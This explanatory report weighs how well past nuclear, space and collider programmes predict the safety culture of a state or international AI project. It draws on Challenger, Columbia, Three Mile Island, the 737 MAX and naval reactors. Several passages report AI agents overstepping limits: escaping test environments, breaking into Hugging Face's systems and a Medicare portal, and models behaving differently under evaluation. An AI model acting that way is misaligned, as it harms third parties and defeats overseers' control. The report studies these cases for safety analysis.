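# How far nuclear, space and collider programmes can predict the safety culture of an AI project

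## What is being predicted, and from which programmes

A megaproject is a very large, publicly funded technical programme. Several of the best known involved dangerous technology. The United States built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, put nuclear reactors into submarines, landed astronauts on the Moon in Apollo and then flew the Space Shuttle for thirty years. Many countries built nuclear power stations. A group of European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that runs the world's largest collider. Officials and researchers have recently proposed a megaproject for artificial intelligence, in which a state or a coalition of states would develop the most capable AI systems itself or pay companies to do so under public direction.

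People arguing about proposals for an AI megaproject often infer its likely safety record from the records of past megaprojects. Those who fear a state project can cite the Shuttle and Chernobyl, and those who want one can cite nuclear submarines and CERN. The strength of the inference depends on exactly what it is used to predict and which programmes it starts from.

### Who needs the inference

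The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises American legislators on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The Commission asked Congress for multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX rating", which puts a defence order at the front of a supplier's queue. Both measures are meant to speed up the work. The Commission uses the Manhattan Project as a model of scale and urgency, and its recommendation contains no forecast of how safely the new programme would run.

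Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, says that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least fifty other analogies for AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the present race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the analogy is misdirecting policy, and she lists safety among three aspects of it that analysts have not examined enough. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose Apollo as the model instead. The two programmes cost about the same, roughly 0.4 per cent of US output a year, but Apollo was public and civilian, and they expect a secret military project to cause distrust at home and a militarised race with China. They also want heavy spending on AI safety research, but their reasons for choosing Apollo are openness, education and spin-off technologies, and do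 not include how NASA handled danger to its crews.

The proposals for international projects make explicit forecasts about safety. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation, sketches a coalition of democracies modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to gain enough of a lead that it could slow down when it mattered. The note lists this room to slow down as an advantage over a purely American project, and extra bureaucracy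 as a drawback that could lead to "incompetence leading to AI takeover". Both are forecasts of how an organisation would behave, and the record of earlier organisations is the obvious place to look for support.

"CERN for AI" is a looser label. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses it for a single civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies. The project would first secure its chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, and only then push far past human ability. His practical argument is that a project well ahead of all others could take its time on safety when it needed to. This assumes that an organisation with time to spare will use it for safety, which one could check against history. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from a European think tank, describes a mainly European institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its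 first three years. Despite the name, the institution would take its research structure largely from ARPA, the American defence research agency.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to make a centralised US government AGI project less dangerous if one happens, including a board that can refuse a training run and a procedure for emergency pauses. It takes no side on whether the government should centralise AGI development. Several of the precedents it draws on come from nuclear regulation, aviation and manufacturing.

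Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI development to one or more companies, with shareholders worldwide and a government setting the rules. He prefers this partly because property law and corporate governance are well established, whereas a purpose-built international body would be relatively untested. His argument therefore also relies on a track record, but that of corporate institutions rather than of nuclear, space and collider programmes.

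The wider debate over state control of AI continues. The R Street Institute opposed such control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in June, and Ackerman (2026) called for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October.

No AI project of this kind is running yet. In mid-2025 Bostrom knew of no frontier AGI effort under an international organisation, nor, on public information, under any national government. The nearest thing in December 2026 is a European laboratory that is still mostly a plan. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that seven European countries launched it in Paris as a non-profit, with computing time from public machines and €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the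 initial funding as over €1 billion and the expected opening as the second quarter of 2027. This initial funding is about a thirtieth of what CFG thought a CERN for AI would need in three years.

Two other government ventures are less similar than they sound. The American Genesis Mission has over $5 billion and 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), but its purpose is to speed up science by using AI. The United States and China agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but this is a plan to talk and includes no joint laboratory. Anyone who forecasts the safety of a state or international AI project therefore has no existing example to study and must draw on evidence from elsewhere.

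### Reference class and safety culture

A reference class is the set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to estimate what a new case will do. A planner who wants to know how late a tunnel will open can study its plans or look up how late earlier tunnels opened. The second method is often more accurate, because the planner's own schedule leaves out problems nobody foresaw. But the planner has to choose a reference class, and every case belongs to many, as the logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century. An AI project could count as a secret weapons programme, a treaty organisation or a government contract with technology firms, and these have different histories.

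The commission wanted to place contracts with leading AI companies, and Forethought would hand development to one or more firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Under either plan, many of the staff would come from an existing AI lab, meaning an organisation that trains the most capable models, whether a company, a state or an international body owns it. They would bring their working habits with them. For at least the first few years, the best guide to how such a project treats warnings might be how its contractor treated them in the year before the project began.

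Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine whether an organisation notices hazards, reports them and acts on them. An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, in which a Soviet power reactor exploded during a test in April that year. In 1991 the same group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues overriding priority and the attention their importance warrants. This requires management to provide a framework of rules, resources and clear responsibility, and staff at every level to respond by asking questions and reporting what they find.

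The group revised its account of Chernobyl in 1992. In its first report, it had mainly blamed operators who broke the rules. By the second, the experts knew more about the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the reaction as they entered the core, and they found the safety culture deficient among the designers and regulators as well as at the plant. For an AI project, the safety culture to be predicted therefore includes that of the contractors, the ministry and whoever is responsible for refusing permission.

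If investigators infer a bad safety culture from an accident and then use that culture to explain the accident, their reasoning is circular. The concept is useful only where someone can observe the habits separately, for instance by counting how many problems staff report and tracking what managers do about them.

Safety culture is only part of what people want to know. An organisation may report every anomaly and still have no way to measure how dangerous its technology is. Predicting how people in organisations behave requires different evidence from predicting how well anyone can measure a hazard, so a reference class that is useful for the first may be useless for the second.

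### The programmes

Six programmes supply most of the historical evidence. The last column leaves out accidents during construction.

| Programme | Dates | Owner | Main hazard | Worst accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | US Army | Explosions, radiation, accidental chain reactions | Explosion at a uranium pilot plant in Philadelphia, 1944: two dead |
| US naval reactors | 1948 to today | US Navy with the civilian atomic energy authorities | Reactor accident at sea or in port | No known reactor accident with harm to the public; the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 aboard |
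| Civil nuclear power | 1954 to today | States and utilities | Damage to the core, release of radioactivity | Chernobyl, 1986: about 30 dead within months, later cancer deaths in dispute |
| CERN | 1954 to today | Member states | Energy stored in magnets and beams; in theory, exotic matter from collisions | Magnet failure in the Large Hadron Collider, 2008: nobody hurt, over a year's delay |
| Apollo | 1961–1972 | NASA | Fire, launch failure, loss of a crew in space | Fire on the launch pad, 1967: three dead |
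| Space Shuttle | 1981–2011 (flights) | NASA | Launch and re-entry | *Challenger*, 1986, and *Columbia*, 2003: seven dead in each |

The six programmes are a small sample, and they are hardly independent, since four are American and two of those belong to one agency. Only CERN is an international body, and its everyday hazards are mild, so supporters of an international AI project have very little direct evidence either way. The last two columns also fail to match on the most extreme risks. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and critics of colliders have worried about the destruction of the Earth. Neither happened, so the accident records of these two programmes cover only much smaller events.

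### Three strengths of prediction

The most ambitious use of such a record is to calculate an accident rate. The Shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, about one flight in 68, and a forecaster in 2003 could have used a rate calculated this way to estimate the risk of the next flight. A rate needs a unit of exposure, such as a flight or a year of reactor operation, and enough units to count. Nobody has settled on the unit for an AI project. It could be a training run, a model release or a day of use by millions of people, and these would give very different rates.

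Hastings-Woodhouse points out that American reactor designers must show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years, and she wants the AI project's board to set acceptable thresholds of its own. Such thresholds are targets that engineers must show they meet, not observed accident rates. She concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe to use, for models much more advanced than today's.

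A more modest prediction is that some mechanism is likely to recur. The standard example is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept a known fault before the *Challenger* launch. Such predictions are conditional. If an organisation is under certain pressures, its staff will tend to go wrong in certain ways. These predictions give no accident rate, since the same mechanism may operate for years without killing anybody. But they can distinguish one proposal from another, which a single average drawn from six programmes cannot. Suppose that an outside deadline makes it easier for managers to overrule an engineer's warning. The project that the commission recommended would have such a deadline from its first day, because its stated purpose is to win a race. Brundage designed his version to remove the deadline. The forecasts for the two projects should therefore differ,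 though it is uncertain whether the governments paying for Brundage's version would keep to his design.

History is probably most often used as a list of practices worth copying, which is its weakest use. Hastings-Woodhouse gives good examples. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical dissent, ideally with members from outside that employee's chain of command. On Toyota's production lines, any worker who sees a defect can pull a cord to stop the line. She would similarly let junior technical staff halt a training run, with more senior approval needed for a longer pause. An American system for urgent intelligence cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year.

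This shows that something worked in one place, but it doesn't predict what an AI project will do. A prediction would also require knowing whether the practice caused the success there and whether the new project would adopt it in earnest. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of retaliation has often kept employees from using dissent channels. A government can order a project to create such a channel, but employees' willingness to use it is part of the safety culture being predicted.

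Even the more modest predictions may transfer poorly to AI because the technology differs. Physicists could use well-tested laws to reason about the chance of catastrophe, as they did in the safety reports on particle colliders, but AI developers may have nothing comparable. AI may also change so quickly that by the time developers learn from an accident, they have already replaced the system involved. Unlike a reactor, an AI model may recognise an evaluation, a test of its abilities or behaviour that usually precedes release, and act differently because of it. Historians and advocates also tend to pick programmes that ended in famous disasters or successes, so they may miss how often the same conditions led to neither.

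## The view that past disasters forecast how AI labs will fail

Some sociologists of accidents hold that organisations under pressure fail in much the same way whatever they are building. If they are right, the Space Shuttle and nuclear power are good evidence about an AI project, even though the technologies are very different. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026), Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues make the fullest case that this holds for AI labs. They give no accident rate, but argue that a mechanism behind earlier disasters is already at work in the labs that would supply many of a state or international project's staff.

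### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of a normal accident after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he sorted technologies by two properties. Interactions are complex when components affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving no time to stop and think. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because people can usually correct a mistake in one department before it harms another. Perrow thought that nuclear plants and space missions had both properties, and that in such systems small failures would sooner or later combine into an accident nobody had foreseen. By "normal" he meant that these accidents follow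 from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

Perrow did not think good management could remove this danger. Complex interactions require operators to be free to improvise, but tight coupling requires them to carry out drilled procedures immediately, and an organisation cannot fully demand both. Extra safety devices help less than might be hoped, because each adds parts that can interact with the old ones.

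Barkett and colleagues cite Perrow in support, but in his theory much depends on what an organisation builds. The theory applies to an AI project only to the extent that AI development is complex and tightly coupled, and parts of it are not. A large training run, for example, takes weeks, and staff can stop it. AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, fit the theory better. During a test in July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents chained together several software flaws, escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this case, small weaknesses combined quickly and in a way nobody had planned.

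Diane Vaughan's theory gives the view much more support, because it depends less on the technology. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the shuttle's loss, Vaughan describes the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to see a departure from safety rules as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. This requires a schedule, some ambiguous warning signs and a run of successes, and almost any large technical programme has all three.

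Vaughan found that conscientious staff who followed the rules still made a fatal decision. In the more familiar account, managers know the danger and gamble to avoid delay. If disasters required managers like that, a new project could protect itself by hiring better people. A forecaster who accepts Vaughan's finding cannot be much reassured by the good intentions of whoever runs an AI project.

### How NASA came to launch *Challenger*

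The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters arrived at the launch site in segments, which workers joined there. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The design allowed for no damage to these rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them to a depth of about a twentieth of an inch.

NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, did investigate the erosion. Tests suggested that a ring would still seal with nearly twice as much erosion, and a second ring served as a backup. When erosion turned up again on flights in 1984, reviewers treated it as expected and acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, criticised officials for claiming a safety factor of three because erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth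 at which a ring failed in tests. Engineers normally use that phrase for strength beyond the expected load. The joint was designed to have no erosion, so any erosion meant that officials did not understand it.

The evidence got worse in 1985. In January, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot that had blown past a primary ring. On a flight in April, a primary ring in another joint failed to seal, and gas damaged the backup ring behind it. NASA then placed a formal constraint on further launches but waived it for each flight that followed. In July, a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in writing that they could lose a crew. The company set up a team to fix the joint, and the Shuttle kept flying in the meantime.

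On 27 January 1986, the forecast for *Challenger*'s launch the next morning was below freezing. That evening Thiokol's engineers advised NASA's booster managers by teleconference against launching with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature yet flown. They argued their case badly. They had seen soot past the seal on the coldest flight but also on a flight at 75°F, and they could not put a number on the effect of cold. NASA's managers attacked the reasoning, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to recommend the launch, without polling the engineers. The NASA officials who gave the final go-ahead never heard about the dispute. *Challenger*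 broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing the crew.

NASA's reviews normally required a contractor to show that its hardware was ready to fly, but on the call before Challenger's launch, the engineers had to show that it was not. This reversal probably decided the matter, because whoever carries the burden of proof usually loses when the data are thin. The engineers' charts also left out the flights without O-ring damage, though including them would have helped their case. O-rings in the joints between booster segments had suffered damage on all four flights with joints below 65°F, but on only three of about twenty warmer ones.

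Vaughan does not accuse the managers of breaking rules. They demanded numbers, as they always had, and for years Thiokol had given them numbers that supported flying. Barkett and colleagues attribute the reversal to a launch schedule that had already slipped several times and to earlier flights, each of which had made the next one easier to approve.

### *Columbia*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX

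Seventeen years later NASA did something very similar with a different part. The Shuttle's external fuel tank was not supposed to shed any insulating foam, but it had done so on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which investigators later found usable pictures. Since the foam had never brought down a Shuttle, managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit *Columbia*'s left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing from orbit, but managers refused because the engineers could not show that the flight was in danger, which they needed the pictures to do. The Shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, again killing everyone aboard. The investigators, whose staff included Vaughan, found that engineers had once again had to prove the situation unsafe, and that there had again been schedule pressure, this time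 from a fixed date for completing part of the International Space Station.

The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* is the best evidence that knowing what caused a disaster is not enough to prevent another like it. NASA staff knew of the commission's report on *Challenger*, and the agency had reorganised its safety offices in response. The case is much weaker evidence that different organisations fail alike, because both accidents involved the same agency and the same type of vehicle.

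Three Mile Island is a more useful case here because a private utility ran the plant. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Believing that the system held too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at a plant in Ohio, where operators had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

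Perrow attributed this accident to a combination of small faults that nobody could have anticipated. Barkett and colleagues point to years of minor anomalies that staff handled through informal workarounds, so people with the authority to act never learned the plant's real condition. Their reading is complementary to his, as they say, but it leads to different advice. Better reporting should help if they are right, but might make little difference if Perrow is right.

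Their third case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had adapted an old design because Airbus had announced a competing aircraft and a new design would have taken longer. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' objections. Although the MAX was neither a megaproject nor a state programme, a company that races a competitor to ship software and does much of its own certification is probably closer to an AI lab than NASA was.

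Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found the same dynamics in every industry. This is the strongest argument that the dynamics are general, though it depends on how the researchers chose their cases. Barkett and colleagues say their own three cases establish how these dynamics work, "not how often they end in failure".

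### Four mechanisms in the record of 2025 and 2026

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from these cases: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four now operate at once in the AI labs, which are young organisations with no mature safety standard. The public record supports some of these claims better than others.

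Production pressure, the pressure to cut whatever slows the work down, has the most direct evidence. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees e-mailed top executives about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), citing a letter by members of Congress, reports their warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This resembles the *Challenger* teleconference, except that the deadline was for a model release instead of a launch.

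Companies do not always give in to production pressure, however. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of a new version of its Astra model because it judged that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). In August it had made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, although this required about a fifth more computing power. Both decisions came after the break-in, which had made caution much easier to defend inside the company.

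False assurance from past success is harder to establish. Barkett and colleagues say that labs treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, so each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. OpenAI's account partly supports this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, OpenAI had also seen models getting out of their test environment and had let the evaluation run, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

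This resembles the early O-ring erosion, but it falls short of the normalization Vaughan described. NASA and Thiokol recorded the damage as acceptable in their reviews for more than four years. At OpenAI, only weeks passed between the first escapes and the break-in, and the published accounts describe people who failed to act on a warning, which happens in many organisations for many reasons. To show normalization, an investigator would need internal documents showing that staff recorded the escapes as expected behaviour and carried on because nothing bad had followed.

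Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an organisation's ordinary division of labour keeps its members from knowing what their colleagues know, even when nobody is conspiring to hide it. The breach of an Australian government website by one of OpenAI's agents is a good test of this idea because parliament has published the correspondence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company e-mailed a public address for reporting security problems. OpenAI said it had found no evidence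 that the agent had reached patient records.

The agent's actions therefore went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took another 29 to tell the Australian government. The two delays probably had different causes. The first was mainly a failure of monitoring, because the evidence was in logs that nobody had read closely. During the second, the security team knew what had happened, but it is unclear who else did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) also reports his promise that OpenAI would in future notify those affected immediately. Kwon's remark about partial information suggests that staff held the news back until they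 understood it better. If so, they chose to delay, and structural secrecy is a poor explanation for that choice.

Vaughan's term better describes what happened on the Australian side. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice the e-mail for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the e-mail arrived. Specialists were checking the report in the usual way, and nobody seems to have done anything improper. A state that ran its own AI project would rely on similar channels.

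Reorganisation can also make it harder to see a risk as a whole. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now hold separate responsibility for biological and cyber risks, and that OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. Whether this weakens the company's understanding of its own risks depends on what information reaches her, which outsiders cannot see.

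Departures of safety staff provide a different kind of evidence, because people who leave can describe what they saw. Barkett and colleagues point to Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI in 2024, and say that several such accounts describe standards eroding through releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. This is almost exactly the process Vaughan described. But staff who resign in protest are not a random sample of those who work on safety, and nobody has compared their number with ordinary turnover.

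The latest departures, which became public in October 2026, were dismissals. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, reportedly after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages in their chats with a researcher at an outside safety group. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns, while the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues may now be slower to discuss their worries with outsiders. Hastings-Woodhouse's point that employees avoid dissent channels for fear of retaliation applies whatever the employer's motive was.

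The remaining mechanism, eroded oversight, fits the labs least well as described. The FAA had long certified aircraft independently and gradually gave much of that role away. Nobody ever had comparable authority over AI labs, so there was little to erode. Barkett and colleagues themselves call the governance of AI embryonic. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Most outside assessors work from public information, and a lab that grants deeper access can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. This resembles Boeing's self-certification. But legal oversight is increasing, since California and the European Union now impose duties on labs that publish or revise safety rules.

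### Drift or learning

The labs' published safety frameworks offer the only large body of data on whether standards are slipping. In them, a lab says which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments across twelve revisions by seven of those developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of research progress, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The revised version dropped the figure and the dates, while the announcement said the company had sharpened its definitions.

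The 75 per cent figure excludes the 173 entirely new commitments that Zhu counted. With them included, weakenings make up slightly under half of all material changes. The coding is also somewhat uncertain, because language models did much of it and Zhu was the only human who checked it. Labs do seem to loosen existing promises often, but it is much less certain that their frameworks have become weaker overall.

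Labs' own accounts of their revisions also failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings clearly, against 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu points out that structural secrecy cannot easily explain this gap, because summary writers who had lost track of the details should have missed both kinds of change about equally often. The gap fits better with the theory that organisations show outsiders one set of rules and work by another. Zhu does not infer intent, and the staff who write these summaries may just be keener to describe what they have added. Either way, the study gives Vaughan's theory only partial support.

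A lab may also be right to loosen a rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a lab may have found its original commitment badly calibrated, or may have changed its public wording without changing its practice. Barkett and colleagues accept this as the most serious limit on their argument. The departures and revisions are equally consistent with normalization and with organisations learning under difficult conditions. Internal records could settle the matter, but investigators can usually read them only after a disaster.

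They propose a partial test. If labs are learning, revisions to their rules should follow new information about safety. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events such as a rival's release, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let a lab adjust its rules to what competitors do should become entrenched. A researcher would record whether each revision tightened or loosened the rules, then compare its date with the dates of safety findings and rivals' moves.

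Nobody appears to have run the whole test. Zhu has coded the direction of change but has not compared its timing with either kind of event. That comparison will be difficult because seven developers have made only nineteen revisions between labelled versions of their frameworks, and major releases are now so frequent that almost any revision will come soon after one. A powerful new model also brings new evidence of danger and new competition on the same day.

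Individual cases can still be suggestive. The third version of Anthropic's policy removed its commitments to pause regardless of what its rivals were doing, which is roughly what drift under competition should look like. OpenAI's August decision to rewrite its framework suggests the opposite, since the company attributed its new safeguards to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might have reached its critical threshold for cyberattack ability. But organisations that normalise deviance also respond to accidents, as NASA did when it redesigned its booster joint after *Challenger*, so such a response is weak evidence of which kind of organisation one is looking at. Warnings that arrive before any harm, like the escapes in late May, are more revealing.

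Barkett and colleagues concede further differences between AI and their historical cases. An engineer can take a booster apart and measure how far gas has eaten into a seal, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model's strange output is a fault. They think this heightens the concern, because people cannot correct faults they cannot see. But it also weakens the forecast, because normalization of deviance presupposes a norm. NASA had a written standard that allowed no erosion. A lab without a standard can become dangerous without departing from one, so counting departures will not reveal the danger.

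The labs also know this literature, which NASA could not have known in 1986. They employ large safety teams, including some of the most prominent people warning about the danger. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help while the structures that cause drift stay in place, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. The loss of *Columbia* partly supports this. It would count in a lab's favour if its safety team had the authority to stop a release and reported to someone other than the managers who want to ship, as Barkett and colleagues recommend.

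Barkett and colleagues say they have largely treated companies and states as one kind of case, although the incentives differ. A government project would have no share price to protect and might have no product to ship, but it could be under pressure to beat a rival state and to meet a date that a minister had promised. They suggest comparing how safety commitments erode under governments with how they erode under markets. Until someone does, we have only the older record, in which a public agency and a private utility both came to tolerate warning signs. That record gives little reason to expect that a change of owner would by itself stop safety commitments from eroding.

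## The view that the safest programmes show what an AI project could achieve

The US government lost two Space Shuttles, but it has also run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 without a reactor accident known to have harmed anyone. Its engineers built the first of these reactors for the military, during an arms race, in under seven years. Someone who thinks a state AI project could be safe can therefore accept most of what Vaughan found at NASA and still deny that it helps much in predicting how such a project would go. On this view, every large programme is under pressure, and safety depends on whether its managers can give in to it.

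The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA with the naval reactor programme, the Navy's submarine safety scheme and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks the US Air Force's rockets before launch. All three did dangerous work for the same government as NASA, which makes the comparison fairer than one between, say, an American agency and a Soviet one. The report concluded that their engineers, unlike NASA's, owned the safety requirements, decided on any waivers and did not answer to the people responsible for cost and schedule. Launches that Aerospace checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector, though the two groups did not fly the same rockets.

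### Rickover's reactors

In 1946 the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and several colleagues to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's own history (2025), physicists already understood the theory, but nobody had the materials or components to put a reactor in a submarine. Rickover took charge of a new naval branch for this purpose in August 1948. He had Westinghouse develop a reactor cooled by pressurised water and General Electric develop one cooled by liquid metal, and his staff oversaw full-sized prototypes. USS *Nautilus* sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy tried both designs at sea and kept the water-cooled one.

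Rickover kept technical decisions in his own office. Its engineers set the standards for every laboratory, shipyard and supplier, and its representatives worked on site to make sure contractors met them. The fleet operates the ships, but only within limits the office sets. Each director serves at least eight years, and Rickover stayed for more than 33.

*Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams, 2026) says that Rickover also chose the people, interviewing every officer himself. He seated each candidate in a chair with shortened front legs, so that the candidate kept sliding forward, and detested answers meant to please him. Those he accepted had to learn why a procedure existed as well as how to follow it. Today's trainees spend 24 weeks on theory and another 24 learning to run a working reactor under supervision, and must then qualify again on their own ship.

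The *Columbia* investigators were impressed by how the naval programme handled disagreement. Its leaders asked for minority opinions and held management responsible for finding the weaknesses when nobody offered one. NASA had an anonymous reporting system, but the investigators' interviews showed that it was hard to get dissenting views to senior managers. They also found that the naval programme had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident, while NASA was not using any of its own accidents to train new engineers.

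*Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, an item from the US military's news service, DVIDS, says the programme has operated 273 reactors for more than 7,700 reactor-years. Williams reports that no reactor accident or release of radioactivity in that time has harmed people or the environment. He is not an independent source, since he heads the agency that helps to run the programme and calls Rickover a personal hero, but a serious release would have been hard to hide because the ships visit more than 150 ports. The record is still too short to prove that the programme is very safe. If the true rate were one accident in 2,600 reactor-years, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of no accidents over this period, and the American target for large meltdowns in civilian reactors is stricter than that rate.

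The safety record is partly due to the design of the reactors. They are small, fairly simple and inherently stable, so they can withstand a sudden change in power without anyone having to act at once. A demanding culture may have led engineers to choose such designs, but it would have been harder for the same culture to prevent accidents with a machine that left less room for error.

### SUBSAFE

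The Navy created its submarine safety scheme, SUBSAFE, after USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. In the Navy's account, given to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), at least one brazed pipe joint probably failed at depth. Salt water then shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last refit, inspectors had tested 145 of them by ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14 per cent of those substandard.

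How good a programme's safety record looks can depend heavily on which failures it counts. The loss of the submarine *Thresher* does not count against the naval reactor record, because the reactor had no accident. But the reactor's shutdown probably left the flooding submarine without the power to climb.

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and it set up SUBSAFE within two months. The scheme covers only what keeps the sea out and what gets a flooding submarine back to the surface. In these areas, workers must sign records of welds, tests and materials, and the Navy will not certify work without those records, however good it is. Programme managers handle cost and schedule, a separate technical authority sets the requirements and approves any exceptions, and a third office audits compliance.

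Sullivan says the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then only USS *Scorpion* has sunk at sea, in 1968, and SUBSAFE had not certified it. *Thresher* was the only nuclear submarine among the earlier sixteen, so better ships probably explain some of the improvement. SUBSAFE's remit is also narrow. It excludes fire safety, so its record does not include USS *Miami*, which the Navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012.

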